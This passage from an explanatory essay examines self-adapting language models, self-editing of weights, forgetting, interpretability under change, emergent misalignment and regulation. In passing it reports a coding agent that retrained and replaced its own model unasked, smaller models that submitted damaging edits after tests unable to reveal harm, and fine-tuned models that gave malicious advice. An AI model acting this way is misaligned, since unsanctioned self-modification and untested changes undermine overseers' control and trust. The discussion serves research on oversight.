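|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own lists, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, its own lists after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so much of the gain came from writing out its implications. Practice at writing the lists added another 7.3 points for one passage but only 2.8 points for 200 passages. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is tiny in the first column and clearer in the second.

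On the ARC puzzles, the model chose its own training settings, such as which rotations to use. With five attempts at each of eight puzzles, its choices led to the right answer 29 times out of 40 (72.5%) after practice, compared with 8 (20%) before.

In SEAL, the model determines what it is trained on, but gradient descent still updates the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a "self-edit" could in principle be any code a system uses to modify itself, though both projects restrict self-edits to training data and settings.

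The method is also slow. Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a practice round with 50 passages and five lists for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which a user's documents rarely include.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

When SEAL learned passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues found that they could still update the model several times without its performance collapsing completely.

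A network with two weights is enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has the weights (1, 0). It correctly answers 1 for the input (1, 0). Now it has to learn to answer 3 for the input (1, 1), but it answers 1. If the error is half the square of the difference, the slope of the error is −2 for each weight. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 then adds 1 to each weight, making them (2, 1). The network now answers 3 for (1, 1), but its answer for (1, 0) has changed from 1 to 2.

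The weights (1, 2) would have given both correct answers, so the network could have learned both examples. Training didn't find those weights because it measured error only on the new example. One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which means keeping the old ones. Another is to discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The SEAL paper suggests a third, penalising the model during practice when its edits damage what it already knows.

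A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to keep learning. One cause is that neurons can get stuck at zero. Some neurons output zero whenever their total is negative. If such a neuron's total becomes negative for every input, a slight change in the total doesn't affect the output, so training doesn't correct the neuron's incoming weights. It doesn't correct the outgoing weights either, because the neuron's output is zero. The neuron stays stuck unless changes in earlier layers push its total above zero again, and as more neurons get stuck, fewer are left to learn with.

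Most current language models use smoother functions, so they should suffer less from this cause. SEAL's sequence of passages tested what the model forgot, and gives little evidence of whether a language model would still learn well after years of updates.

### Memory that changes at several speeds

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to reduce forgetting through the network's design. They point out that the parts of a transformer update at two extreme speeds. Attention takes in each new token immediately, while the neurons' weights never change after training.

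The Hope design adds intermediate update speeds. It replaces a block of neurons with a chain of blocks that update after different amounts of text, so one might change every few hundred tokens and another every few thousand. The fast blocks pick up new material quickly but soon overwrite it, while the slow ones keep older material for longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still have it, so the network can partly recover what it forgot.

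Hope also has a smaller memory that controls some of its own learning. As Hope reads, this memory generates the values it will store, the step size for each correction and the rate at which old contents fade. In an ordinary network, people choose the step size. Hope's initial weights still come from earlier training, so people remain involved in how it learns.

The clearest test of forgetting used two languages new to the models, Manchu and Kalamang. An ordinary model that learned from its input could translate either language to some extent if it learned only that one, but its performance dropped sharply when it learned one after the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned the languages in sequence and did almost as well on both as the ordinary model had done on each separately.

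However, a memory that compresses text loses details. On one test that hides several pieces of information in a text of about 16,000 tokens, a transformer scored 61.4% and Hope scored 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so the extra memory seems to work better as an addition to attention than as a substitute. The Hope models were also small, with at most 8 billion weights, and Behrouz and colleagues tested them on only one or two new subjects or collections at a time, far fewer than a model would meet in daily use.

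### A model that edits its own weights

In SEAL and test-time training, gradient descent computes the new weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed gradient descent in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and asked it to improve at mathematics.

Each session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. The model can then write Python code that reads and changes its weights. It can also run itself up to 20 times, to answer more problems or to record its internal activity. In a "paired test", the original and the edited model answer the same problems with the same random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random word choices. The software blocks gradients and every other training tool.

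Nearly all the practice answers that the model finished were right, but it ran out of tokens before finishing many others. On one problem, it repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered.

In an early session, it compared its activity on 20 answers that finished with its activity on 20 that didn't. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, u, which it scaled to length 1. It then weakened that direction in a table of weights W through which a layer adds to the residual stream:

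new W = W − αuuᵀW

Here uᵀ is u written as a row, and α sets how much to weaken it. A small example shows what the formula does. Take

W = [[2, 0], [1, 1]], u = (1, 0) and α = 0.5

where each inner bracket is a row of the table. Then

uuᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

uuᵀW = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

new W = [[2, 0], [1, 1]] − 0.5 × [[2, 0], [0, 0]] = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]

For the input (1, 1), the old table gives (2, 2) and the new one gives (1, 2). The edit halves the part of the output along u and leaves the rest unchanged. In general, it multiplies the part along u by 1 − α.

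The model first tried this in its late layers, where the two kinds of answer differed most, but its tests showed that this mostly did harm. It then moved to layer 8 with α = 0.05 and got better results in all three tests, where accuracy on 39 practice problems rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 problems it had never seen, with eight answers per problem and a higher length limit, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. A gain at least that large had a 3.8% probability of occurring by luck, which is weak evidence by itself.

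### Eight sessions

Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on 256 practice problems that the model couldn't read, and the model decided whether to go ahead. They report all of the first eight sessions:

| Session | Edit | Decision | Change on 490 new problems, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | Submitted | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
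| 2 | W − 5uuᵀW in layer 63 | Submitted | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | Withdrew | |
| 5 | A memory-decay setting changed in 1 layer | Withdrew | |
| 6 | A memory-decay setting changed in 9 layers | Withdrew | |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The best edit raises the time-step bias instead of using the formula with u. This bias is a set of trained constants in the 48 of the model's 64 layers that use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. According to the model, raising the bias makes old material fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Session 2 uses the formula with α = 5, which multiplies the part along u by −4, reversing its direction and making it four times as strong.

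The gain of 6.6 points is very unlikely to be luck. Of 3,920 pairs of answers, the edited model alone was right in 439 and the original alone in 182. Chance is still a poor explanation after allowing for the eight sessions. Fan and colleagues had also chosen the problems and the test in advance.

It is easy to misread what improved, though. The edit of session 8 reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, so finished answers rose from 66.4% to 73.9%. Among finished answers, the share that were right barely changed:

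before: 57.2 / 66.4 ≈ 86%

after: 63.8 / 73.9 ≈ 86%

The model seems to have learned to finish its answers more often rather than to reason better. That is still useful, and it requires no extra computation for each answer. But the edit adds one number to similar constants in 48 layers, and a person or a simple search program might also have found it. A good comparison would be a program that tries such changes at random with the same number of tests.

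The sessions also don't build on one another, because each starts from the original weights and a submitted edit replaces the previous one. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions. But three edits were submitted, and three edits of different quality would come in order from worst to best by chance one time in six. The procedure didn't ensure that order either. The check on the reserved problems rated session 2's edit at 6.6 points and session 8's at 2.5, although session 8's did better on the new problems.

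All 490 problems came from the same pool as the practice problems. The results therefore don't show whether the edits caused forgetting, meaning damage to other skills such as translation or writing.

### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to smaller models in the same family. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits. About 90% of its code failed, and it wrote that it was a text model without weights it could edit.

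The 4B model ran 17 paired tests of its original and edited versions. In each test, the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none, yet the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model added random noise to its last layers and tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It submitted the edit anyway, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to 0%.

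Each of the smaller models had only one session on its own weights, which is little evidence for comparing sizes. The 27B model also withdrew its edit in its first session, which had the same token limit as theirs, and in five of its eight later sessions. The smaller models might have done better with more sessions, so we can't tell from these results whether the jump at 27B is a threshold. The models differed most clearly in how they used evidence, with the largest changing its plans when a test went badly.

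### The damaged copy

In another experiment, the researchers damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one table in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the table's usual spread. The copy then solved none of 200 new problems. The researchers told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

After several wrong guesses, the model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight in most of the tables that layers use to write their output. The damaged table had a ratio of 1,397, and no other was above 163. The model then capped each weight in that table, and in 19 other suspect tables, at 15 times its own table's median.

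The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the model's change to the damaged table, the copy solved 55.0%. The model had therefore found the fault, but it lost much of the benefit by also changing 19 healthy tables. Although it had tested the repair only on written mathematics, the copy's accuracy on tasks with images also rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

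This is good evidence that the model can diagnose a fault it knows nothing about in advance. But the fault was easy to spot once the model calculated the right ratio, and easy to repair. The repaired rows don't resemble the originals, so the repair worked by shrinking the noise rather than recovering their old values. Noise in the same rows had hardly affected the model at 20 or 60 times the usual spread.

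"Self-repair" also overstates what happened, because a healthy copy of the model did the reasoning and repaired a damaged copy. The three smaller models also had a healthy copy to do the reasoning, and they failed. The 9B model's code even printed a figure for the damaged table that was about eight times that of any other table, but the model did not act on it.

### When the edited model writes the next edit

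Fan's sessions leave open whether such gains can accumulate. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, tested this with a system called SELFWRITE and a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each generation has four stages:

1. The current model answers 500 fresh mathematics problems, four times each.
2. In eight separate sessions, it studies its answers and its activity and writes a program that builds an edit. Some of the tools apply the same uuᵀW formula.
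3. The software grades all eight edits on a hidden set of 500 problems, called the gate.
4. If the best edit beats the current model there, it becomes permanent, and the edited model writes the next round of edits.

Accuracy on the gate rose from 73.95% to 76.45% over the first four generations, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points. The fifth generation brought no gain, contrary to Zhang and Li's statement that every later generation "still finds a further improvement".

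These gains are probably too high, because the gate both selects the edits and measures them. If eight edits had no effect at all, the luckiest would still appear to help. Fan's intervals reach about 1.5 points to either side, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.75 points. With errors of that size, the best of eight useless edits would show an average gain of about

1.42 × 0.75 ≈ 1.1 points

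where 1.42 is the average maximum of eight random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. SELFWRITE's largest step was 1.20.

The 500 test problems that played no part in the selection give a fairer measure. Accuracy on them rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The model attempted each problem four times, so this is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems it solved at least once rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, an increase of 11 problems.

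Zhang and Li give no interval or significance test for this result. Fan's intervals came from almost as many problems, with twice as many answers to each. If the uncertainty here is similar, the true gain could be zero, even though the measured gain was 1.45 points. This comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, and SELFWRITE's answers may vary less. The gain may well be real, but one run with such a small difference doesn't establish it.

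The evidence that gains accumulate over successive edits is weaker still, because Zhang and Li report test scores only for the original and final models. Nearly all of the improvement might have come from the first edit. They could check this by scoring every generation on the test set, with more answers per problem, and by comparing the run with one in which the original model writes all the edits. The run does show that a model can go through four rounds of its own edits without breaking, at least in mathematics and with a gate to reject bad edits. Each edit is a short program that people can inspect, but that does not mean they could still understand the model after hundreds of edits.

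Ashby argued that when a machine seems to reorganise itself, something outside it is making the change. In SEAL, that outside influence is still largely the training program. In Fan's sessions, one copy of the model writes new weights for another, but its own weights stay the same while it edits. SELFWRITE comes closest of the three to a machine that reorganises itself, because the edited model becomes the next editor, so its weights help determine how they will change. However, people still wrote the instructions, the tools and the rule for accepting an edit.

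Researchers chose to let these models edit themselves. By contrast, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by Irregular in September 2026, describes a coding agent that was given a routine maintenance task and retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had told it to.

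## Whether constant change defeats understanding

A model that rewrites its own weights seems almost impossible to study, because it may have changed by the time anyone has explained it. This worry lies behind step 4 of the argument, that systems which keep changing themselves would be harder to understand than frozen ones. In full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An explanation describes a network at one moment.
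2. A self-adapting network changes faster than people can explain it.
3. Every explanation is therefore out of date before anyone can use it.
4. Each copy in use may change in its own way, so an explanation of one copy may not fit the others.

The conclusion in point 3 follows only if a change in the network makes the old explanation wrong, which doesn't always happen. If further training slightly changed every weight in the network that adds on a clock face, every line in a printout of the old weights would be wrong, but the network might still use the same trigonometry to add.

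Knowing the rule by which a network changes sometimes helps people understand it too. For growing neural gas trained on customer data, the rule is nearly enough, because each unit still represents a typical customer after any number of updates. Gradient descent on text doesn't guarantee that any particular neuron will keep representing the same kind of thing, so researchers have to test how much of an explanation of a language model still holds after further training.

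### Small changes on record

An edit to a large model can be tiny on paper. A table of 5,120 by 5,120 weights has about 26.2 million entries. The simplest kind of edit, called rank-one, multiplies a column of 5,120 numbers by a row of 5,120 numbers and adds the result to the table. Recording it takes only

5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 numbers

or about 0.04% of the entries, although the edit can alter all 26.2 million of them.

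Zhang and Li keep records of this kind for their self-editing model, so a person can undo any accepted edit. They also limit the size of each edit. An edit to a table can combine at most 64 rank-one edits, and its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can be at most a tenth of the table's.

That limit is looser than it sounds. Suppose a table of n by n weights has norm N. For an input of length 1 in a random direction, the output typically has a length of about N/√n, because the table's norm is spread over n directions of input. A rank-one edit can concentrate its whole norm on one direction. For an input in that direction, an edit at the limit adds an output of length 0.1N, which is

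0.1N ÷ (N/√5,120) = 0.1 × √5,120 ≈ 7

times the usual output. So an edit within the limit could drown out the rest of the table for a few inputs and hardly affect the others. The limit also applies to each edit separately, so a long series of edits could add up to a much larger change.

A large change to a network can also leave much of an explanation intact. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that after half the weights of Gemma 3 1B were removed, a sparse autoencoder built for the original model still reproduced the pruned model's activity well, missing 2.4% of the variation compared with 1.1% before pruning. The number of weights that change is therefore a poor guide to how much of an explanation survives.

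### What survives fine-tuning

The best evidence on whether our understanding of a network survives change comes from fine-tuning, in which people train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning is only a stand-in for self-adaptation, because people choose the examples.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how the model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model reads what is in each of seven boxes (the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on), then has to complete "Box F contains the". A circuit of 72 attention heads got this right 66% of the time, as often as the whole model. The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions. The circuit kept 97% of the full model's accuracy in a version trained on users' conversations, and 89% and 88% in two versions trained on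 arithmetic. The heads still worked the same way, by passing along the position of the right item.

However, arithmetic training had raised the full models' accuracy on the boxes to 82%, and a new search in those two versions found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all the old ones. The old explanation was still true, but it now left out more than half of the heads involved.

Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that their models did badly at first. Most of the parts in each circuit stayed the same during fine-tuning, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the parts did. Some of that gap is expected, because a connection survives only if the parts at both ends do. If a circuit loses a tenth of its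 parts at random, it loses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its connections even if nothing else changes. But the result suggests that explanations last better when a model improves at something it could already do than when it learns something new.

Explanations may also last longer if they are made later in training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed the features of two small Pythia models through training. Features appeared and vanished about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 features in each model stayed recognisable for most of training, and removing them together did more damage than removing a similar number of less persistent ones, although the margins of error overlapped in the smaller model. The texts that activated these persistent features settled early, but the directions representing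 the features kept shifting. Researchers could therefore have a correct label for a feature but lose track of its direction.

Something similar seems to happen to activation monitors, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, such as a harmful request. A typical monitor measures how strongly the activity points in one fixed direction. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, built monitors for two models and kept them fixed while changing the models in twelve ways. Each monitor's score was the chance that it ranked a random example of trouble above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Storing the weights less precisely lowered the score by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Across all the changes, scores fell by at least this much 57% of the time for monitors that detect private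 information, but 8% of the time for monitors that detect requests a model should refuse.

The information was usually still in the changed models, since new monitors trained on them recovered most of the lost performance. A correction that realigned the new activity with the old repaired all 111 failures in Duan's repair test, using little compute and no labelled examples. This is good evidence that a change doesn't always mean starting again, but someone has to know that the model has changed before they can apply the correction.

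### Keeping pace

If most of an explanation still holds after each change to a network, researchers can study just the difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that as models become more complex, understanding what changed is more valuable than analysing each new model exhaustively.

Whether people can keep up then depends on three quantities. Suppose a full explanation takes a time T, the model changes once every U, and each change spoils a share s of the explanation. Researchers keep up if

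s × T < U

With T = 100 days and a change every week, they can keep up if each change requires redoing at most 7% of the explanation. If the model changes every ten minutes, the limit falls to about 0.007%. Point 2 is therefore plausible for a model that learns from every conversation, but it isn't true of self-adapting systems in general. AI agents might shorten T, but people would still need time to check the agents' reports.

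The crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder, is one tool for finding differences between two versions of a model. It is trained on the activity of both versions on the same text and learns one list of features for both. Each feature has a direction in the old version and another in the new. If the old direction has shrunk to nothing, the feature looks new. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the penalty for using too many features can shrink an old direction to nothing even when the old version uses the feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to small, narrow changes. In tests on ten altered models, the adapted method found directions that caused the new behaviour, and did about as well as methods without any autoencoder.

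A simpler method is to subtract one version's activity from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the results. Scaling up the average difference and adding it to the fine-tuned model's activity made the model write text like its fine-tuning data. For example, training on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. With the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee for the cat". An AI agent that had these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models.

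However, the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. A model that learned from all its users would presumably be trained on very varied data, so its changes might be much harder to interpret than those in these experiments.

### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence for the moving-target argument is that a narrow change can affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming as well. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't occur with secure code, or with insecure code presented as educational.

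Other narrow data can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. The edit can also be as small as a single rank-one correction, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). In the table above, a correction of this kind takes 10,240 numbers to record. A reader with a complete log of such an edit could not use it to predict behaviour like the bank robbery suggestion.

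Wang and colleagues looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning, then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model. They found ten features that made the original model misbehave when strengthened and made the altered models behave better when weakened. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. They propose that GPT-4o had already learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthened this imitation, which then affected its answers on every subject.

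If this is right, the change was broad because it strengthened something already in the model, and knowledge of the old model helps to explain the new one. An experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) supports this. The researchers identified a direction for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, and then added the old direction to the new model's activity. Fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and adding the old direction lowered it to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. The direction therefore still worked after fine-tuning, but it undid at most about half of the increase.

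There is less agreement on whether different altered copies share the same cause. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion weights, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far they pushed it towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five every time, which would almost never happen by chance. Restoring the original output of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. The test used only nine questions, though.

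Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that copies can also differ in important ways. The direction associated with misalignment was similar in copies trained on medical or financial advice, but not in one trained on insecure code. A copy trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction from it instead raised the figure to 15.28%. This is good evidence for point 4, because a repair that works on one copy could make another worse.

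Li and colleagues could also partly predict which questions would get worse answers after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each question was from the average training example in the original model's activity. Questions closer to the training data tended to get worse answers afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect match. That figure is for groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for single questions would be less reliable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

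Some of the more reassuring results may depend on details of the data. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore a misaligned GPT-4o. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in a model with 14 billion weights, but the effect largely disappeared once they made the good answers about as long as the bad ones. Internal signs that earlier research had linked to misalignment also didn't reliably match the model's behaviour.

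The case supports both sides. Explanations of the original model's parts remained useful after the change, which counts against point 3. But anyone who had tested GPT-4o and concluded that it gave safe answers would have been wrong after one small round of training. Conclusions about behaviour therefore seem to go out of date sooner than explanations of parts, and they are often what people most need.

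As Wang and colleagues point out, they also had the advantage of already knowing about the bad behaviour, being able to produce it easily, and comparing two versions of the model separated by a short round of fine-tuning. Researchers studying a system that had adapted for months might have none of these advantages. Wang and colleagues did find that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their tests found no misaligned answers at that level. This could serve as an early warning, but mainly for a problem that people have already learned to recognise.

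### Limiting what can change

Another reply to the moving-target argument is to build systems whose important parts can't change. Cho, Li and Adhikari (2026), in *Tree of Concepts*, did this for medical records. A small decision tree defines a fixed set of concepts. Updates can change how the system recognises the concepts and uses them to reach a conclusion, but not what they mean, so its explanations stay comparable over time. *From Weights to Features* (2026) applies a looser version of the idea to language models. It measures how much each feature drifts during training and confines each update to the features the new task uses.

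The drawback of fixed concepts is that a system can't form new ones. If a new disease appeared, the system could describe patients only in the old terms until people added new ones.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

Lawmakers have already had to decide how to approve products that may change after approval. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which its preamble explains as an ability to learn that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", the definition also covers models that don't change after deployment.

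The Act's main rule on such changes covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These need an assessment before they go on the market and another after any "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application each time. Under the agency's guidance of December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. It should also specify whether updates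 are automatic, and whether they will be the same on every device or let copies diverge from one hospital to another.

A plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. Each new version would have to find at least as many strokes as the last on a fixed set of scans, with no more false alarms. The regulator approves a range of possible products and a test for staying inside it, instead of one fixed product, and nobody has to understand the weights.

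This works well when people can list in advance what might go wrong. Stroke software can miss a stroke or raise a false alarm, but a chatbot can fail in many more ways. For example, it might advise someone to rob a bank, and tests that covered only the subject of its latest training might not reveal this. The tests would have to cover all the chatbot's abilities, and nobody has a complete list of those.

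Under the EU Act, an unforeseen change that affects a high-risk system's compliance counts as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. But somebody has to notice the change first, and a system that learns all day could change many times between checks.

It is safer to let a separate copy learn and to release it only after it passes the tests, as Xie's SoftModel does. Users then always have a frozen model, and researchers have two fixed versions to compare. Step 4 is much weaker against a system like this, although the tests could still miss an unforeseen change. But the model in use can't learn between releases, so it doesn't adapt in real time as Grossberg wanted. The moving-target argument is much stronger against systems that do, especially if each copy learns separately and nobody keeps the earlier versions.

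## Whether self-adaptation would be a capability threshold

A system that learns all day is hard to check, but people might accept that if it could do things no frozen model can. Step 5 of the argument is that it could, because self-adaptation would be a capability threshold. "Threshold" can mean at least three things:

- a sudden jump in measured ability, as models get larger or gain a new part
- a missing ingredient, without which some tasks stay out of reach however good a model is at everything else
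- a line in a developer's safety policy, past which the developer must take new precautions

One of these can exist without the others. For example, the legal alcohol limit for drivers is a line, but nothing sudden happens to a driver who reaches it.

A frozen model that saves notes isn't self-adapting, because its weights and wiring stay the same. Step 5 is therefore plausible only if changing the weights achieves something that keeping notes doesn't.

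### The case for lasting learning

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI can't get far beyond human ability by imitating people, because good human data is running out and doesn't contain the theorems and inventions nobody has thought of yet. They want agents to learn from experience, meaning data that an agent produces by acting and that can improve as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

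They also want an agent's experience to continue for months or years. A language tutor could follow one person's progress over that time, notice gaps and adjust its teaching.

Silver and Sutton's argument supports learning from experience better than it supports self-adaptation. AlphaProof made its hundred million attempts during training, and a developer can freeze a model after such training. Silver and Sutton also say in a footnote that an agent may adapt by any means, including feedback in its context, so a frozen AI tutor with good notes might meet their criteria.

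*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to step 5. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored 0 for storing long-term memories. The tests for this ability include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week.

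Hendrycks and colleagues call a model's inability to retain what it learns after training "amnesia" and think it is perhaps the most significant bottleneck to AGI. They say developers mask it with very long inputs, which require a lot of computation and fail once a task has built up days or weeks of context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the weights, such as the pair of low-rank matrices that test-time training adds to a model.

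How bad the zero looks depends on how one combines the scores. In a simple average, other abilities make up for it, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can really count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with totals in which strength in one ability can't fully compensate for weakness in another. One total of this kind is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Suppose GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 10% of the maximum and nothing else changed:

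average: from 57% to 58%

geometric mean: from 0% to 49%

The model gains the same ability in both cases, but the gain looks like a breakthrough only under the geometric mean. A jump in an overall score is therefore poor evidence that memory is a threshold, and judging whether it is one requires looking at which tasks the model can now do.

There seem to be no official scores for newer models, since the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September 2026, though, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, wrote "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, objected that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. The consultancy Forrester sided with Huang in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, but added that what Astra learns "dies with the run" and that current models don't adapt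 to a person's preferences over months. This is an opinion and not a test result, but Forrester describes the same gap as Hendrycks and colleagues even though it thinks AGI is already here.

### Learning a game without new weights

The strongest evidence against a missing ingredient comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come with no instructions. A player has to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. Earlier in 2026, leading models could hardly play at all. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. (ARC Prize is the organisation that runs the test.)

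By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reached 99.9% when the testing software also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With this added memory, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning, which was higher than it scored with notes alone at any reasoning setting.

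OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual software dropped the oldest part of the history when the model's context filled up, so the model lost what it had learned about the game. Condensing the history instead gave a higher score with less output.

Astra also learned quickly. With the better memory and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It wrote notes in its own compressed shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control moved, and which moves to make next.

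These results look like a threshold in the sense of a sudden jump. ARC Prize's *Results* lists nine models with ARC-AGI-3 scores between 7 October and 17 November 2026, all either below 6% or above 97%. Memory seems to explain much of the difference, as Hendrycks and colleagues would expect. But the memory consisted of notes and saved reasoning, and nothing in the results suggests that Astra needed new weights.

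ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but doesn't claim it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. A player also doesn't need to remember one game to play the next, so the test provides little evidence about learning that lasts for months.

Models can complete some long tasks in the same way. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. By late 2026, models had also proved major open theorems. As far as is publicly known, none of these models changed its own weights while working.

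### What notes may not cover

It is hard to find a task that leading models fail only because their weights stay fixed. The best candidates involve a lot of experience that is hard to summarise.

Suppose an employee reads for four hours of each working day at 250 words a minute. That is 60,000 words, or roughly 80,000 tokens. A context of 175,000 tokens, the size OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol, would be full after about two days. A working year of 250 days would produce

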